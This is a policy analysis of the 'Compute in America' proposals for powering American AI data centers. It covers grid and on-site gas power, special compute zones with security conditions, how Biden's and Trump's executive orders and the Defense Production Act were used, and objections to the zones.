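The grid has done better than Fist and Datta expected. SemiAnalysis found that every major AI cluster except Elon Musk's ran on grid power, including Abilene and Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin, Georgia and Arizona. Fist and Datta's October 2024 report ruled out using the grid for multiple new gigawatt-scale training clusters before 2030 on the path they saw. New Carlisle and Abilene now each have about 1.2 GW of total power, so that claim looks wrong, unless a cluster only counts when all of it works on a single model.

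Abilene also illustrates the concern about power supply in "Compute in America". The Information reported that Oracle's Larry Ellison had spoken of up to 20 buildings there, but that the Texas grid could power only eight until new transmission lines arrived several years later. The site also has its own gas turbines.

Musk's company xAI generated its own power, as Fist and Datta recommended. Its first Memphis site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Satellite images in Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* later showed nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, expected data centers with their own power to total 3 GW by the end of 2026. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's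 database have 20.4 GW of total power, so on-site generation is still a small part of the supply.

On-site generation will probably become a much larger part of the power supply. According to Rabobank, a grid connection takes 36 to 84 months, while a data center takes 12 to 24 months to build. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generation (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). Most of the equipment burns gas, as Fist and Datta expected. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview found that gas made up about 75% of the generating equipment it could identify, and that almost no developer planned to build renewables in the short term.

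Developers have kept building despite the turbine shortage by buying other machines. They have used generators on truck trailers and turbines designed for cruise ships, according to E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*. Oracle has ordered equipment from the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy for Stargate New Mexico. Small generators usually waste more fuel than a large power plant, but that matters little to a company whose chips cost twenty times as much as its electricity.

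Fist and Datta were right to predict that newer power sources would come later. Microsoft's deal to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island has a target date of 2027, and Amazon wants 5 GW of small reactors by 2039, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive AI data center buildouts are squeezing energy supplies*.

### Whether American supply can grow fast enough

Fist and Datta used a forecast that American generation would grow by only 30 GW by 2030, which now looks much too low. By mid-2026, companies had 52 GW of gas plants under construction, 76% more than six months earlier, according to Global Energy Monitor figures in Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects*. Another 326 GW was at earlier stages, though historically only about 30% of proposed gas plants have gone into operation. Some of the new plants will only replace coal plants, 35 GW of which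 were due to close by the end of 2029.

Peak solar output on the main Texas grid also grew quickly, from 4 GW in December 2020 to almost 30 GW in September 2025. That is nearly as much growth as the forecast allowed for the whole country. But solar isn't firm power, and panels average only a fraction of their peak output over a full day.

Electricity demand has also started to grow after almost two flat decades. In 2025 the Energy Information Administration expected commercial electricity use, which includes data centers, to grow by 3% that year and 5% in 2026, according to American Experiment's *Boom or bust?*. These forecasts cover consumption by only one group of customers, so they are weak evidence of how much generation grew.

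Analysts still disagree about whether power supply will keep up. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing. PJM, the largest American grid operator, could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to meet its projected demand, and the Texas operator forecasts a shortage in the summer of 2028. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks the country will "probably" manage, even though its AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if growth continues. Ostrovsky reasons, as Fist and Datta did, that companies that can afford the chips can also pay a great deal for power, and high prices attract suppliers.

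### Flexible demand and batteries

Another objection is that AI data centers don't need power at every hour of the year. Utilities build the grid for a few hours of peak demand, so much of it stands idle the rest of the time. A Duke University study, discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, found that the existing grid would have room for 76 GW of new data centers if they cut back for the equivalent of about 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. On the playbook's figures, this would waste about $28 of hardware per H100 each year, so firm power for those last hours is worth very little.

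Ostrovsky replies that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. The spare capacity is also scattered. When Epoch AI looked for underused gas plants, the best location had about 800 MW to spare. Flexible demand would therefore be more useful for powering many medium-sized campuses than a single 5 GW one, which makes linked clusters more attractive.

Solar panels with batteries are a harder substitute. To run a 1 GW site through a 14-hour night, a company would need 14 gigawatt-hours of storage and several gigawatts of panels to charge it during the day. Ostrovsky notes that current battery systems run down after a few hours. They are better suited to covering short peaks in demand on the grid, and a data center that used them this way could stay on the grid without slowing its chips.

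### How much has gone abroad

In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The five largest sites in November 2026 are all American. The move abroad that Fist and Datta feared has not happened on the scale they described, although their warning covered new capacity through 2030.

There are also large sites outside the United States. A campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, as many as Colossus 1. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to open with 250,000 in December 2026 and grow to 2 million by January 2028, which would make it larger than Colossus 2 is today. Meta's Hyperion should be nearly twice as large as the UAE site by then. China has plenty of electricity but fewer good chips. Epoch AI reported in November that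 Huawei's site at Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Power may have been a problem despite America's lead. The playbook gave other reasons to build in the United States, such as the supply of skilled engineers and American export controls on advanced chips. Companies may have stayed for those reasons despite slow grid connections and expensive generators.

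## Special compute zones and what the government did

Fist and Datta proposed special compute zones to address delays in getting power. In these zones, the government would help companies with clusters of at least 5 GW if the companies protected their AI models from foreign governments' hackers. The government has since offered much of the help but dropped the security conditions.

### The security bargain

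In the playbook, the Institute for Progress described weak security at AI companies as a market failure. If a rival state steals a leading model, the whole country may suffer, but the company that built it has to pay for its protection. Good protection is expensive and slows work, so a company that invests in it may fall behind competitors that don't. Fist and Datta wanted the offer of fast access to power to give companies enough reason to pay for strong security.

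The research organization RAND defines five levels of security for AI models. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. The playbook does not use these levels, but its aim of defending against "the most sophisticated attackers" is closest to level 5.

In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview with both authors soon after the playbook appeared, Fist said the models would probably get stolen eventually despite the protection. But he expected companies to use their most powerful models internally before releasing them, when fewer people have access and the models are easier to guard. Even delaying the theft would help, because American companies could meanwhile use the models for research and cyber defense.

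The bargain works only if companies need the government's help. A company that can find its own power has little reason to accept expensive security rules, and companies built Colossus 2 and New Carlisle without any special compute zone. The government also loses its leverage if it gives everyone the same help without conditions.

### The cost of uncertainty

Fist and Datta argued that investors avoid new kinds of power plant partly because nobody can predict how long they will take or what they will cost. They called this the cost of uncertainty. Investors respond by raising their hurdle rate, the lowest yearly return they will accept. For example, a project that pays out after five years must return $1.61 per dollar invested at a hurdle rate of 10%, but $2.49 at 20%. Delay also raises the amount a project must return. If the payout takes ten years instead of five, the project must return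 $2.59 at a hurdle rate of 10%.

A power project usually needs investors who own a share of it, lenders, and a customer who agrees in advance to buy the electricity. Each wants someone else to bear the uncertainty. The Institute for Progress gave the example of NuScale, whose small modular reactor was the first to win American design approval. A group of Utah utilities had agreed to buy 26% of the output of its first plant at $59 per megawatt-hour. When material prices and interest rates rose, NuScale asked them to buy 80% at $89, and the deal collapsed.

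AI companies had plenty of money, but they mostly signed agreements to buy power once a plant was running, which left the early risk with the developer. Amazon was an exception, investing $500 million in the reactor company X-energy. Gas plants also carried a risk for AI companies, even though the technology was proven. The playbook cites estimates that a gas plant takes 9 to 17 years to pay for itself, while AI chips last about four, so a company might want to switch to cheaper power long before it recovered its investment.

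Lawsuits add uncertainty. Speaking for the Institute for Progress in May 2025, Datta described the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line, whose developers started the public approval process in 2014. They had their first local and federal approvals by 2020, but litigation delayed completion until 2024. Datta said agencies also spend years making their reviews lawsuit-proof before they approve anything.

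### The five proposed actions

The playbook asked the president to take five actions, none of which needed a new law:

1. Appoint an AI data center czar to coordinate the agencies and deal with companies.
2. Review federal land and other assets for possible zones, including retiring coal plants, which already have grid connections.
3. Use the Defense Production Act to put data center equipment first in line, finance power plants and simplify environmental procedure.
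4. Create categorical exclusions from NEPA so that federal loans can pay for early work on a project, such as design and ordering parts.
5. Help companies secure their data centers, with intelligence agencies testing defenses, screening staff and checking shipments.

The fourth action concerns federal loans. The Energy Department's loan office can't release money until it has finished its NEPA review, which for a new reactor effectively means waiting for the nuclear regulator. A developer may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before then. Much of that money goes to paperwork and parts that don't harm the environment, so Fist and Datta wanted the department to exempt this spending from the review. This could save a lot of time. According to government figures in the playbook, full environmental impact statements took an average of 4.6 years in 2012, while the Energy Department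 typically handled categorical exclusions in a day or two.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president order suppliers to fill certain contracts before others. Fist and Datta wanted the government to use it for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear, and for their parts and materials. This would help data centers quickly, but it would not by itself produce more turbines, so other customers would wait longer. Title III lets the president expand production with loans, purchases and other financial support.

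Fist and Datta also saw the Act as a way to reduce environmental procedure, though their legal argument for this was less secure. Title III allows lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and they thought this might let agencies waive NEPA review for the most important projects. They admitted that this would break with current practice, since projects under the Act had always needed NEPA reviews and federal regulations required them. They also suggested using NEPA's emergency procedures, as the Defense Department did during the 1990 Gulf War, and keeping classified details from the public, which would make lawsuits harder to bring.

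### Biden's order and Trump's order

President Biden had started on parts of this agenda three weeks before the playbook came out. In the White House's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025; Order 14141), he told the Defense and Energy Departments to each find, if possible, at least three sites for leading AI data centers. Companies would compete for leases, aim to start building by January 1, 2026, and reach full operation by the end of 2027.

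President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with Order 14318, the White House's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

| | Playbook | Order 14141 | Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | Clusters of at least 5 GW | Data centers able to train leading models, on federal land | Data centers needing over 100 MW of new power, and makers of their equipment |
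| Power | All sources, with gas in the near term | New clean power | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other steady sources |
| Environmental review | Categorical exclusions and possible NEPA waivers | Categorical exclusions and a shared review | Categorical exclusions and less review of federal funding |
| Equipment shortages | Priority orders | Possible federal purchases of transformers | Financial support for manufacturers |
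| Security conditions | In return for federal help | On federal sites | None specific to data centers |
| Defense Production Act | Central to the plan | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Fist and Datta wrote that Biden's order had three problems: it had no comprehensive plan for faster permits and no tools to fix equipment shortages, it required clean energy, and its security rules were too weak.

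The first criticism is only partly fair. Order 14141 called for a single environmental review of issues common to AI data centers, so agencies would not have to repeat the work at every site. It also let the Energy Department buy transformers and resell them later, to give manufacturers enough certainty to expand. But it did nothing about the shortage of gas turbines, which worried Fist and Datta most.

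Biden required companies to obtain enough new clean power to match a data center's use hour by hour. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. Fist told ChinaTalk that companies could not install that technology in time. Trump dropped the clean power requirement and explicitly included gas turbines and coal equipment.

Under Biden's security rules, companies on federal sites would have to follow technical standards for protecting their buildings, hardware and models, report on their investors, and let the government's AI Safety Institute help evaluate their models for national security risks. The Defense Department had a year to write stricter rules for computing hardware, with penalties, and the Energy Department was to apply much the same rules on its own land. Fist and Datta complained that such standards would not stop the best state hackers,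 so they also wanted direct help from intelligence agencies.

Trump's Order 14318 widened this gap. It mentions national security several times, for example by making projects that protect it eligible for help, but it sets no rules for how companies guard their data centers or models. Agencies could still put security terms into individual leases, but a company can now get faster permits and possibly federal money without first making the commitments that Fist and Datta wanted in return.

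The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the president told agencies in a memorandum to plan for high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies. NIST, the federal standards agency, also drafted a document on threats to AI data centers, with basic recommendations. These steps resemble the playbook's fifth action, but the Wilson Center doesn't connect them to power or permits.

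### How the government used the Defense Production Act

Trump used the Defense Production Act for energy, but not in the way Fist and Datta had proposed. On April 20, 2026, he issued five determinations under Title III that allow the Energy Department to offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and cost-sharing, according to Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026). One of them, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), declares transformers, transmission lines and other grid equipment essential to national defense. It waives some of the Act's requirements for such spending but does not waive NEPA or mention AI.

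The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* points out that Biden had also issued determinations on grid parts, which makes this step less radical than it might seem. Trump's determinations named no projects, sums or deadlines, according to the construction magazine ENR. Energy Connects' *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects* reports that gas turbine factories could be eligible for money. Funding them would address the turbine shortage by increasing supply instead of moving data centers up the queue.

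Congress had made $1 billion available, and the first projects came in the autumn. One was a transmission line in Alaska, partly to serve military bases. In October, the Department of Energy promised up to $50 million for better wires and monitoring on existing power lines in a region where large users are increasing demand (*Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). The department expects this to add 290 MW of transmission capacity one to four years sooner than ordinary upgrades would. That is about 6% of what a 5 GW cluster would need. Boudreau (2026), in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, reported that the department was turning to the $1 billion because an older grid grant was running out.

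### The federal sites and the grid

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites for AI data centers in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, and later selected four for a first round. It chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at one of the four, the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, for a data center with its own power supply. When the Wilson Center reviewed progress on August 27, 2026, Amentum had no final lease and still needed permits and security reviews. Biden's timetable had called for construction on federal sites to start eight months before that review.

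The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, checked the 103 recommendations in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and found that the administration had completed a public step on seven and partly carried out 54. Nine more were in progress, and the center could not verify the other 33 from public information.

Two data center projects, the developer QTS's expansion in Richmond and the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio, had joined FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits for large projects and publishes their schedules. But the Wilson Center found no evidence that permitting had sped up, and it could not attribute any completed data center or delivered megawatt to the plan. It blamed the general difficulty of building in America more than the administration.

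The lack of new power after 13 months is weak evidence that the policy has failed, because the playbook gives three years as a fast time for building a large gas plant. The lack of measurably faster permits is more worrying, since permit decisions should speed up well before new plants are finished.

Grid connections may matter more than federal land, because most large AI sites use the public grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power transmission, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. As of the August review, the Wilson Center saw no sign that connection times had fallen.

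In September, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026) named 31 grid projects that the department intends to help fund. The $1.9 billion program should add 23 GW of grid capacity, according to *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding* (Howland, 2026). This would let the grid carry more electricity, which would still have to be generated. In October, the department offered another $237 million for American-made and refurbished grid equipment in *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity* (2026).

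But Trump also restricted imports of grid equipment, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* expect this to make projects slower and more expensive.

### Did the series influence policy?

There is little evidence that "Compute in America" influenced Biden's order. Only the short proposal in Fist and Datta's October 2024 report came early enough to do so, and the White House was already discussing AI infrastructure that September. According to Order 14141, the White House had announced a task force on AI data centers by October 29, six days after the report came out.

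Trump's order came five months after the playbook and did some of what Fist and Datta had asked for, such as allowing gas and creating categorical exclusions. But these ideas were common among people who wanted to build faster. When Jordan Schneider interviewed Fist and Datta for ChinaTalk, he already assumed that Trump would drop the clean-energy rules. Trump's order contains none of the playbook's more distinctive ideas, which were zones for 5 GW clusters, priority orders for turbines, and help in return for security.

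The term "special compute zone" spread a little. Fist himself used it in a chapter of the 2025 Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of proposals for the federal government (Fist's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* (2025)). A better sign of influence is its use by C3 Solutions, a free-market environmental group. C3 Solutions' *Prioritizing Speed-to-Power for AI Infrastructure on DOE Land* summarizes the group's comments to the Energy Department. The group asked for special compute zones where the department would have to decide on permits within about six months, with approval as the default. It also wanted to use the Defense Production Act. However, the summary includes no request for security commitments, and in it the group argues that speed should come before all other goals.

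### Objections to the zones

One objection is that the zones would give public land and money to very rich companies. Fist and Datta answered that the public would get better security in return. Biden's order also made companies pay market rates for land and pay for the necessary environmental reviews and transmission lines. Without security conditions, this answer no longer works, although the public might still benefit from having the data centers in America. Other electricity customers could also end up paying for new grid equipment. In July 2026 the White House and Congress were both trying to prevent this, according to *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026).

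Another objection is that faster permits would weaken environmental protection. Datta told ChinaTalk that he did not want to free companies from environmental rules, only to simplify the procedure and reduce lawsuits. This is a good defense of categorical exclusions, because a project that skips detailed NEPA review must still obey laws such as the Clean Water Act. But in the playbook, Fist and Datta also suggested a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act, which would remove a real protection as well as paperwork by letting projects proceed whatever their effect on protected species.

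The zones would also reduce local control. Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on Biden's order, told ChinaTalk that building on federal land avoids many state and local land-use permits. He considered this a major advantage, but people who live nearby would lose some of their say over noise, water use and pollution. The Institute for Progress went further and suggested that the Defense Production Act might let the federal government override local zoning and state environmental rules. Fist and Datta offered no detailed answer to residents who might object.

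Schneider also asked whether a president could use the Defense Production Act to give a political ally all the gas turbines. Datta replied that Congress would soon have to renew the Act and could add safeguards. Schneider warned that strict background checks could drive away Chinese researchers, whom American AI companies need.

Della Rocca worried that aggressive use of emergency powers could slow projects down. If the government relies on a broad reading of the law, opponents have a better chance of persuading a court to halt construction. A company given a NEPA waiver to avoid years of review could then face years of litigation.
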